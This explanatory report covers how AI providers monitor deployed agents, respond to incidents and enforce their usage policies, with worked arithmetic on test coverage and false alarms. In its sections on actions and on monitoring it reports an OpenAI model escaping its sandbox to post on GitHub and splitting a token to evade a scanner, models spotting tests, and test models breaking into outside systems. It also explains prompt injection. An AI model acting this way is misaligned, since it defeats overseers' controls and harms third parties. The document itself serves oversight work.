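# How AI companies monitor deployed agents, respond to incidents and enforce their policies

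## AI agents, their providers and trust-and-safety teams

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. It can buy a seat on a flight to Denver rather than just describe the flights, as a chatbot would. Agents are now consumer products. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened its personal agents, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. One use suggested in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is noticing that a recently bought television has dropped in price and starting a refund request once the user approves.

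Companies test agents before release with evaluations and simulated attacks, but some failures appear only in real use, so a company's responsibilities continue after the release. A company that provides agents should monitor them at work, enforce its rules on what customers may do with them, respond to incidents, and notify the people affected. It should also check that its own rules do not cause harm, since an agent can hurt someone by following a rule to the letter.

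### A trip, a browser and a stored card

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return flight from Chicago to Denver and two nights in a hotel, for under $600, using the user's stored card. OpenAI advertises Dots for tasks that include travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

The core of an agent is the model, a program that takes in text and images and produces text. The model cannot open a web page by itself, so ordinary software feeds it input, reads its output and carries out any action the output calls for. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Dots agents run on its GPT-6 Astra model and that each one gets its own cloud computer.

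The first input is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the agent. The company might instruct the model to ask before paying, for example, or to prefer refundable fares. Next come the user's request and a list of tools, in this case a browser and a means of payment. The model's first output is likely to be a tool call, such as one to open an airline's website. The software opens the site and passes the contents back to the model as new input. The model then makes another call, to enter the dates or sort the fares, and this repeats until the model produces a final message or something stops it. A run is one attempt at the task from start to finish, including every message, tool call and result.

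Permissions determine which of those calls take effect. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for US Pro subscribers, has strict permissions. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the agent assembles the purchase, but the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet pays with a substitute token, so the agent never handles the card number, and OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

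Looser versions are coming. OpenAI told customers that it expects them eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on amount, category or period. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that, under a deal between the two companies, users would set spending caps, restrict merchants and choose when to require approval, while Visa handles fraud and refunds.

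*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent if it meets four conditions. The system must do most of a task without continuous input from the user. It must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls in a row on its own. It must be able to change things in the world as well as converse, and it must cope with vague instructions and new kinds of task. Yonadav Shavit, then on OpenAI's policy staff, argued in a talk on his team's research, *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems* (2024), that no line separates agents from other systems and that the problems grow with the degree of independence. A survey needs a cut-off to decide what to count, but a sliding scale is more useful for working out a provider's duties, because a booking agent that pauses before every payment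 leaves much less to catch afterwards than one that can spend a monthly budget without asking.

### Provider, deployer, user, outsider

Shavit gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to order a California roll from a Japanese restaurant, only for the assistant to buy a non-refundable $2,000 plane ticket from California to Japan. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, or trained it to ask when a request is unclear. The company that built the assistant could have required confirmation before any payment, or monitored for risky actions. The user could have withheld the card number. Because each of them could have prevented the loss, Shavit worried that each would leave it to the others. He proposed assigning practices to every party in advance, so that after a failure people can ask who did not follow theirs.

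The provider is the company that develops the model or agent and offers it to others. The deployer is the business or developer that builds on a provider's model and runs the agent for itself or its customers. Shavit's example of a deployer is Harvey, a firm that built a legal assistant on OpenAI's models. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI is with Dots.

Many deployers build their agents on models from a few providers. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A provider's decision about what to watch for can therefore affect products that carry other companies' names. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single party, including the provider, has all the evidence of harm. That evidence is spread across cloud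 companies, deployers and the applications that use a model's output.

The user gives the agent its task. An outsider is anyone who has not agreed to deal with the agent but whose website, account or property it touches. In the Denver booking the airline is an outsider, and it may well object. On 11 November 2026 United (2026) announced steps to keep unauthorised personal agents off its digital platforms and to stop them from coming in through travel agencies and aggregators. United said that customers who share a password with an agent expose their data, and that the agent may make unintended purchases, change bookings or spend frequent-flyer miles. It also said that check-in requires a human to confirm that the bags contain no banned items, such as explosives, and that an agent cannot properly do this. Steele noted that Amazon had already moved to block Muse, Meta's shopping agent.

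OpenAI, by contrast, has published guidance for merchants and explained that websites must make sure they do not block agents by accident if its wallet is to work. An outsider who wants to refuse agents must first recognise them, which is often hard because most of the products in the index do not disclose to third parties by default that they are AI.

### Where trust-and-safety teams came from

The staff who deal with such problems usually work in "trust and safety". The term came into use between 1999 and 2010 and covers the teams at internet companies that protect users from harmful and unwanted experiences, according to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a guide from the field's professional association. The online marketplace eBay adopted the term early, using "trust" to mean buyers' and sellers' trust in each other and in the company, and "safety" to mean keeping these users from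 harm.

Before then, moderation was mostly improvised. Website owners deleted comments and blocked spammers themselves, and almost no technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. Social media greatly increased the amount of work. By the mid-2010s, the largest platforms had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing it, according to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026).

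Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, studied eBay's documents from 1995 to 2007 and concluded that the phrase "trust and safety" gave a moral justification to central control. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had hoped that the community would police itself, but under Meg Whitman the company chose a regulated "well-lit marketplace" and presented corporate vigilance as protection of users. Citron and Waldman argue that companies have lately dismissed trust-and-safety staff and removed safety features, and that the remaining work is increasingly about compliance, with paperwork replacing collaboration. The same could happen at AI providers, and a provider that can document its monitoring may still catch very little.

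The marketplace side of this history fits agents better than the social-media side. Early teams worked on fraud, scams and spam, which involve accounts and money, and a booking agent with a payment card raises similar problems. Some trust-and-safety staff have also moved to AI companies. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, previously built the trust-and-safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*.

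### How AI companies divide the work

At Anthropic, one team, Safeguards, does most of the trust-and-safety work. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the company's usage policy, the published rules on what customers may use its models for. It also runs monitors, which are programs that read runs or conversations and flag those that look harmful. Its monitors are versions of Claude, each set to look for a particular kind of violation.

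A flag can lead to an enforcement action, which is any step a provider takes in response to a breach of its policy. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation, stop a reply, warn the customer or close the account. The monitors have to process trillions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, without producing too many false positives, which are harmless runs or accounts flagged as harmful. A smaller group investigates serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how this group tries to identify who is behind them, bans the accounts and passes what it learns to the people who maintain the monitors.

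At OpenAI, by contrast, the Intelligence and Investigations team looks into misuse, and partner teams use its findings to write policies and build protections, according to the job advertisement *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*. The role differs greatly from the original work of trust-and-safety teams. The investigator must distinguish normal task execution from "persistence, workaround behavior, or capability expansion", so an investigation may focus on the model's behavior even when no customer has been dishonest.

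Google's trust-and-safety organisation has staff who coordinate emergencies. Jolanda Kumakaw, a manager there, described the role in *Expect the unexpected*, the slides for a talk. One person keeps the authoritative record, informs executives, assembles the response teams and is responsible for the outcome. The slides also help to distinguish this work from the security team's. A cybersecurity incident concerns the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, as when an intruder gets in, while an AI incident concerns the model's output.

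Agents blur that border. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a hotel's web page, and the agent carries them out. Kumakaw classifies this as a mixed case, a security incident with an AI connection. The boundaries between jobs are also unclear. A technical threat investigator job advertised at OpenAI covers criminal use of the models, abuse of the platform and threats to OpenAI itself.

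Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend in the first place. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, its Safeguards team tests models with outside experts on the topics of its policies, while separate research teams study risks that may arise later, such as AI that conducts AI research unaided. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) explains that the Responsible Scaling Policy separately covers catastrophic risks, while the usage policy is part of a wider effort on issues ranging from fraud to child safety. Alignment research and monitoring also overlap. At OpenAI, for example, the alignment research in Sheahan (2026), *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used a monitoring team's material, people's responses in real conversations, to find misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

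Lawyers focus on what the law requires and what the company may be liable for. Many platforms set up trust-and-safety teams partly to comply with statutes on online content, and in some companies the team grew out of the legal department and still works closely with it, according to TSPA. The two can still disagree after an accident, when an investigator may want to publish sooner than a lawyer would.

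### Why actions are harder to moderate than text

Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, while agents can cause it directly. Shavit recalled an Air Canada chatbot that gave a passenger false information about a discount. The passenger still had to buy the ticket, which an agent would have done itself.

Unlike a bad post, which a moderator can take down, an AI agent's action may be impossible to undo by the time anyone reads about it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described running a new model, built to work alone for very long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing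 code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub as the contest asked. OpenAI reports that staff quickly closed the entry. By then, other contestants had seen the method and used it, and six successive record submissions cite it.

Shavit saw two weaknesses in the natural safeguard of asking a person to approve important actions. People who have to approve too many actions start approving them without reading. An agent may also get around a ban on one kind of action. For example, if it cannot make purchases but can send email, it can ask someone else to make them.

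Harm can also build up over steps that each look acceptable. The same OpenAI model, working on a different problem, tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that graded them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and had the program rejoin them as it ran, so the full token was never exposed to the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking each action is insufficient, and that a monitor must also assess "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" Anthropic faced a related problem at the account level, where an automated influence campaign may break no rule in any single exchange. It therefore uses a program that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries.

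AI agents also affect people who never agreed to the provider's terms of service. A user has accepted those terms and can complain to the provider. The contestants on GitHub had no such relationship with OpenAI, and a hotel that receives a false booking has none with the company that made the agent.

Moderators have some controls over actions that they lack over speech. Many actions pass through a payment network, a login or a similar checkpoint where a company can hold them, and some payments can be reversed. A provider can also remove one tool and leave the rest of the service running. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people send spam, and prepared a way to switch it off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

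### Deployed agents and internal ones

OpenAI was running the model in the GitHub episode internally, not selling it. Companies run many agents internally for research, engineering or tests, whereas deployed agents work for customers. Internal agents are harder to study from outside. The index by Staufer and colleagues leaves them out because it covers only publicly available products, so most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies' own disclosures.

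Some of the five duties change for an internal agent. A usage policy is less useful when there is no customer to warn or ban. The agent can still harm outsiders, though, and the company still has to detect trouble and contain it by halting runs or revoking credentials. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model and restored limited use only after adding a monitor that reads whole runs. The company expects this work to grow. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally rise with the models' abilities, and cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

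Whether the GitHub episode was an incident depends on the definition. An incident usually means an event in which an AI system causes harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues compared definitions and found that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. The published training trick harmed nobody, so a company using the OECD's definition could leave the episode out of its records, along with the broken sandbox that made it possible.

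## Why testing before release cannot replace monitoring afterwards

A provider could accept that agents sometimes do harm and still conclude that the remedy is better testing before release, because faults are cheaper to fix then and no customer has lost money yet.

The case for monitoring agents after release, as well as testing them before it, rests on four premises. Tests cover a small set of tasks that the company anticipated. The tools, websites, permissions and attackers that an agent meets change after release. Some harm is visible only across many runs or accounts. Companies also keep updating the models, system prompts and filters that they tested. If these premises are true, a passed test is evidence about one version of an agent in one set of conditions, and it becomes less informative as either changes. A provider has a duty to avoid harming people for as long as it runs the agent,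 so passing a test before release cannot fulfil that duty months later.

### What 3,000 clean runs can prove

Suppose a provider runs a booking agent 3,000 times before release and the agent never buys the wrong ticket. Let p be the true probability of a wrong purchase on any run. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests of the same size would produce at least one failure.

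If n test runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. At 10 million runs a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 wrong purchases daily. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 runs are too few to show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the provider would need 30 million clean test runs, which is three days' worth of real use.

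The calculation assumes that test runs resemble real ones as closely as a random sample of customers' requests would, and that the graders notice every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 20,000 failures a day.

Resemblance between test tasks and real requests is harder to guarantee. If the agent always fails on trips with a stopover that requires a transit visa, and one request in 10,000 involves such a trip, a random sample of 3,000 requests has only about a 26% chance of including one. After release, about 1,000 customers a day would run into the problem. If staff write the test tasks by hand, they will miss it unless somebody thinks of transit visas.

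*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why testing can miss a failure. Real queries may differ from test queries, and even if they don't, there are often orders of magnitude more of them. To address the second problem, the paper scores each test input by how close it came to causing a failure, then uses the trend in the highest scores to estimate how bad the worst case will be among many more queries. A test can therefore provide a warning even if no failures occur during it.

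The forecast goes wrong, however, when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that it underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models. The paper proposes fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to predict, but this would not show a provider which customers had encountered those failures.

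Agents are harder to test by sampling than chatbots are. An agent that chooses among five actions at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion possible sequences of actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence and failure in advance. Testing long sequences also costs so much more than testing single replies that most deployers cannot afford reliable coverage.

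Models can also recognise tests. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, but real traffic only 5.4% of the time. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even very many passed tests may be weak evidence of how it behaves with customers.

### Websites, permissions and attackers change

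In November 2026, United announced steps against unauthorised agents, which changed the conditions for any agent that books flights. A blocked agent might stop, buy from another seller or look for a way around the block. A provider that had tested its agent on United's website in October would not know which of these the agent would do.

Users also change the conditions an agent works under. Someone who lets an agent book travel may later connect a work email account or raise the spending limit. The same mistake can then do more damage, even if the agent doesn't make it more often. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) warns that incorrect use can lead to catastrophic performance, and a test of the model alone is unlikely to reveal how customers will misuse or misunderstand it.

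Attackers have an advantage over a fixed test because they can study the released product and keep trying. A defence that stopped every prompt injection in the test suite may fail against one that somebody writes a month later. The provider can add that attack to the suite only after finding it in use or learning of it from someone else.

### Harm that no single run reveals

Suppose a booking agent slightly favours one travel site and pays $4 more per trip than it needs to. Each purchase would look reasonable to anyone reading a single run, but over a million bookings customers would lose $4 million. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew attention to this type of harm, which may affect thousands of people and be impossible to observe in any one of them. NIST, the US government's standards institute, published the report as NIST AI 800-4.

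Agents can also cause trouble together when each behaves sensibly. If thousands of them each hold a seat on the same flight while their users decide, the flight will look full and other passengers may pay more. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this, or a fraudster who splits a scheme among 50 accounts so that every request looks harmless. The provider can detect the scheme only by comparing accounts, and there are no customer accounts to compare before release.

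Automated monitors also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A provider that monitors only its own logs would therefore be making a mistake similar to relying only on its own tests, so it also needs a way for customers and outsiders to report harm.

### The product itself keeps changing

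Providers replace models, edit system prompts and adjust filters while customers are using the product. Any of these changes can introduce a fault that the original tests could not have found. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. Deployers also make changes. If a travel company rewrites its system prompt in the same week that the provider updates the model, neither company will have tested the combination.

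Even if a provider repeats its tests after every recorded change, the results may not hold until the next one. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of one agent in commercial use, found that the agent's performance also changed at times when the company had recorded no release.

The same analysis shows how easily a company can misread its own monitoring. The mix of human reviewers who scored the agent changed over time, which hid a real improvement until the analysis adjusted for it. Severe failures also followed a different trend from the agent's more routine behaviour, so an average score could rise without severe failures becoming less common.

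### Why the duty falls on the provider

The four premises show that test results go out of date. Who should monitor an agent after release is a separate question, and the answer depends on who can act. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can usually see the model's output, update the model and cut off access. Deployers share the duty because they control the agent's permissions and know what it is supposed to do.

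The argument is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A participant in a NIST workshop called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Their developers are much less able to fix problems after release, so testing beforehand matters more.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they go on the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that regulators may still know little about how agents behave. Providers can generally meet the Act's duties to update risk assessments and technical documents through periodic reports, but an agent's risks depend on where people use it and change as it adapts to new tasks. The paper suggests that regulators need to continuously observe what agents do, which would require staff and technical infrastructure as well as rules.

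### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues studied current practice and its problems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two had 33 specialists from federal agencies and 26 from universities, civil society and industry. The third, for members of a NIST consortium, had 157 participants, including model developers, deployers and independent evaluators. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops by theme.

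The report proposes six categories of monitoring. Applied to a booking agent, they might work as follows:

- **Functionality** concerns whether the system still works as intended. Does the agent still choose the right dates?
- **Operational** monitoring covers the infrastructure. Do bookings fail because a server is slow?
- **Human factors** are about how people and the system interact. Do users understand what they are approving?
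- **Security** includes both attacks and misuse. Is a hotel's web page feeding the agent hidden instructions?
- **Compliance** means following laws and other rules. Does the agent give customers the price information that the law requires?
- **Large-scale impacts** are the wide effects of a system. Are agents making travel more expensive for people who do not use them?

Most companies know how to check whether a server is working, but the participants had more trouble with other kinds of monitoring. They reported a lack of trusted standards, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another said it was unclear what to do once a monitor found an anomaly. Companies often lack a reliable set of correct answers to compare a system's output against, and their logs may be scattered over many machines. Some participants said that many organisations do not check for breaches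 of their terms of service at all.

Other obstacles have more to do with incentives than with technique. Monitoring costs money, especially for long agent tasks, and customers may not want to pay for it. Companies have little reason to publish incidents that embarrass them. Logs contain private information, so better monitoring can be more intrusive. The participants also disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

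The report is good evidence that practitioners see a need for monitoring, but weaker evidence that monitoring works, because the authors collected opinions and papers and did not measure whether monitored systems did less harm. Their literature search also ended in June 2025, before many of today's consumer agents existed.

### Keeping a running agent close to the one that passed

An agent that remembers earlier sessions may save a false statement from a website and rely on it weeks later, so its behaviour can drift even if nobody updates the software. In its governance framework for agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to check after deployment that an agent works as expected and that drift or changes in its surroundings have not affected it.

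The company needs a record of how the agent behaved when it passed its tests, and a way to compare its current behaviour with that record. The comparison should not depend on the agent's own account of what it has done. If the developer also saves copies of the agent's memory at intervals, the company can restore an earlier copy after finding a problem.

The controls for stopping an agent should be outside its reach so that it cannot disable them. They should also allow responses short of a complete shutdown, such as slowing the agent down, pausing it or cutting off one account. A deployer can decide which response suits which problem because it knows more about the setting. For example, a travel company might pause an agent after one strange payment but only record a strange search.

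The Singapore framework also calls for human approval at important points, including irreversible or high-stakes actions and unusual behaviour. Companies can relax these requirements as an agent builds a good record. Monitoring provides that record as well as catching failures, so without it a company would have no sound basis for giving an agent more independence.

### Objections

**Monitoring often comes too late.** A monitor that detects a non-refundable purchase an hour later does not protect the customer who was charged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* concludes that people need to oversee agents while the agents are working, because mistakes can be costly or irreversible. The provider needs a check, such as a spending limit or the user's approval, before any action that can't be undone takes effect.

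Detecting a fault after it has harmed some customers can still protect others. An agent that fails 10,000 times a day makes about 417 wrong purchases an hour. If the provider finds and stops the fault within the first hour, it prevents more than 9,500 wrong purchases that day. Testing can also cause harm itself. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

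Companies can and should repeat their tests throughout a product's life, and the tests are getting better. OpenAI now takes conversations that users had with an existing model, removes the model's last reply and has a new model write a replacement. Graders then count how often the new model misbehaves. Because the requests are realistic, the new model is much less likely to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of this simulated traffic as a test, about the same as for real traffic.

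Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked the forecasts against what happened after release. Among the types of prohibited content whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But overall it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The largest error was for a trick in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

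Simulating agents is more complicated, because replaying the Denver booking with real tools would buy another ticket. OpenAI's researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on 120,000 runs by agents that OpenAI's employees had used, and gave the imitating model access to the original runs and records of earlier tool responses. A model then did little better than chance at telling the simulated runs from the real ones.

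This is probably the best argument for relying more on testing, but the method itself depends on monitoring. It needs records of how people used the previous model, and only measurements after release can show whether the forecast was right. OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, behaviour just below that threshold could occur almost 50 times daily. Past conversations may also be a poor guide to how people will use the model once the company adds a new tool. Tests cannot stop a run in progress or identify the customers who need a refund, however often a provider repeats them.

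**A serious risk is that a provider releases an agent too early and counts on monitoring to catch the problems.** Participants in NIST's workshops described a mindset of "move fast and break things" even in fields where mistakes have grave consequences. Releasing too early makes test subjects of customers and of outsiders who have not agreed to anything.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when a failure is rare and catastrophic, because the first case after release may be a disaster. Testers can deliberately create the dangerous situation in a closed environment. A provider that finds a severe fault this way should fix it before release, however good its monitoring is.

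Monitoring also takes preparation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and operating conditions may be permanently lost if a company does not collect it from the start. To calculate a failure rate, for example, a company needs to know how many runs took place as well as how many went wrong. A company is not ready to release an agent until it has decided what to record, who will read the records and how to stop the agent. Outsiders will find it difficult to verify whether a company is ready, since the company usually holds both the test results and the logs.

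The table compares the two activities.

| | Pre-release testing | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| **Question asked** | Is this version safe enough to offer? | Is the agent causing harm now, and to whom? |
| **Data** | Test tasks, simulated attacks and replayed conversations | Real runs, patterns across accounts, and reports from customers and outsiders |
| **Timing** | Before launch, and again before each significant update | From launch until the last agent stops running |
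| **Who acts** | Developers and testers, who can fix a fault or delay the release | Providers and deployers, who can block an action, halt runs or withdraw a tool |
| **What counts as failure** | Misbehaviour in a test beyond the limit that the provider has set | Harm or a near miss in real use, even if the agent broke no rule |

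## Monitoring: what providers can see and how they judge it

Sidhu and colleagues define incident monitoring as systematically collecting data that lets an organisation detect an incident and understand its causes. For an agent, the data includes records of its runs and of any changes to its instructions or permissions. A person or a program then has to examine the data and decide whether something is wrong.

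Logging only records what an agent does. A travel company that stores every run of its booking agent but never reads them will learn of a wrong purchase only when a customer complains, though it can then reconstruct what happened. Auditing periodically checks whether a company does what its own rules or the law require, for example whether its monitor ran all year. Repeated testing uses tasks that testers choose, so it cannot show what happened to a particular customer.

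A provider that runs the model on its own computers can see whatever passes through the model, including the web pages the agent reads and the forms it fills in. If the agent books a hotel room, the provider usually cannot see whether the hotel honoured the booking, which perhaps only the deployer or the customer knows.

### Checks while the agent works

Providers monitor in layers, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The first layer works while the model is running and consists of filters and fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless).

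Suppose the booking agent opens a hotel's page containing a prompt injection that tells it to send the user's card details to a stranger. A live check can examine the page before the model receives it, or the model's next tool call before the software carries it out. If the check raises an alarm, the software can hold the call, ask the user or end the run. The agent has to wait for every such check, so the provider needs it to be fast and cheap to run, and usually uses simple rules or a small model to check a short piece of text. This can miss mistakes that depend on context. A $210 payment to a hotel in Denver looks fine on its own, even if the hotel is in Denver, North Carolina, and the user meant Denver, Colorado.

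Because an agent's actions can cause harm directly, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report whose authors include staff at OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, calls for automated systems that monitor an agent as it acts and either stop it or alert a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether they are reversible, and what its design allows it to do. An agent that transfers money, remembers earlier sessions and picks its own tools needs much more monitoring than one that summarises documents with a fixed set of tools.

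The report concedes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which is already expensive. It also warns that a badly calibrated system may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures, and it leaves open whether companies have enough incentive to pay for a good one.

The cost can fall, however. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's live classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations and at first added 23% to the computing cost. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky. Checking an agent will probably cost more, because judging a payment may require looking at the 40 steps before it.

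Srikumar, who also worked on the Partnership on AI report, and Nguyen advise companies to monitor most heavily where the stakes are highest. They complain that companies now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

Some people would rather restrict agents than monitor them, by running them in sandboxes and limiting what they can do. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions work only against failures that somebody has predicted. OpenAI's long-running model is evidence for this, since it escaped a sandbox that should have held it. Restrictions still make a monitor's job easier. If the booking agent's card has a $600 limit, the agent cannot spend $10,000 of the user's money in the hour a monitor takes to notice a problem.

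### Slower review, stored logs and people

Whatever the live checks flag goes to a second layer, where a larger, slower model can read the whole run. This review might show that the user had asked for Colorado, or that they wanted to make a payment to an unfamiliar website. It often finishes after the action has taken effect, but the system can still halt the rest of the run or alert someone while the hotel allows free cancellation. Speed matters even at this stage. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

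A third layer consists of periodic searches of stored logs. These can reveal problems that nobody was looking for when the runs took place.

Anthropic ran an unusually large search of this kind in 2026, mostly on transcripts from testing and training rather than from customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the company came across a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth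 incident from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that had signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed those transcripts in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is good evidence that similar incidents were not common, but weaker evidence that there were no other incidents. A search that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The first stage could also pass on only those transcripts that showed the signs it was set up to detect.

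In the last layer, human investigation, people read the runs that remain, work out what the agent did and decide whether it was wrong. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. When a monitor flags an agent's decision, the reviewer has to determine whether the agent made a defensible judgment or discriminated against the client, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. They also cite a finding that 71% of cybersecurity staff who review alerts experience burnout.

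### Actions, runs, accounts and groups of accounts

A provider also has to decide how much of an agent's activity to examine at once. The smallest unit is a single action, such as making a payment or deleting a file. Checking actions one at a time is the only way to stop a harmful one before it takes effect. This works well when the action is bad in any context, such as sending a password to a known criminal website, but badly when the harm depends on what came before.

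*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives an example of this. A user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact list contains three people with that name: a colleague, a former classmate and a gym trainer. The agent assumes the user means the colleague, sends the money without asking and reports success. Because the payment and the final message both look ordinary, only someone who reads the whole run and sees the three names can spot the mistake.

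Reading whole runs also fails when a customer spreads a scheme over many of them. One refund request for a damaged suitcase is normal, but 40 from the same account with the same photograph are suspicious. The provider can see this repetition if it reviews the whole account, but it can also misread what it sees. A security company that tests its clients' defences every day may look like a persistent attacker. And if a travel company serves a million people through one account, the provider may be unable to tell one person's requests from another's.

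The largest unit of monitoring is a group of accounts. A provider that compares accounts may detect a fraudster who runs 50 of them, because the accounts share a payment card or use nearly identical instructions. It may also notice a fault in the agent itself, if cancellations double across thousands of unrelated customers on the day of an update. But innocent customers can share features too, such as an office network or a popular instruction template. A fraudster who divides the work between two providers' models may go undetected by both.

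### Why most alarms are false

Harmful runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a provider handles 10 million runs a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its first monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which produces 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A second check of the flagged runs keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, which leaves about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones.

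| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All runs in a day** | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| **After the first monitor** | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| **After the second check** | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

In general, if a fraction p of runs is harmful, and a monitor catches a fraction r of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are true is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). When p is much smaller than f, as it is here, most alarms are false even if r is 100%. Halving the false-positive rate would nearly double the 0.9%, while catching all 100 harmful runs instead of 95 would barely change it.

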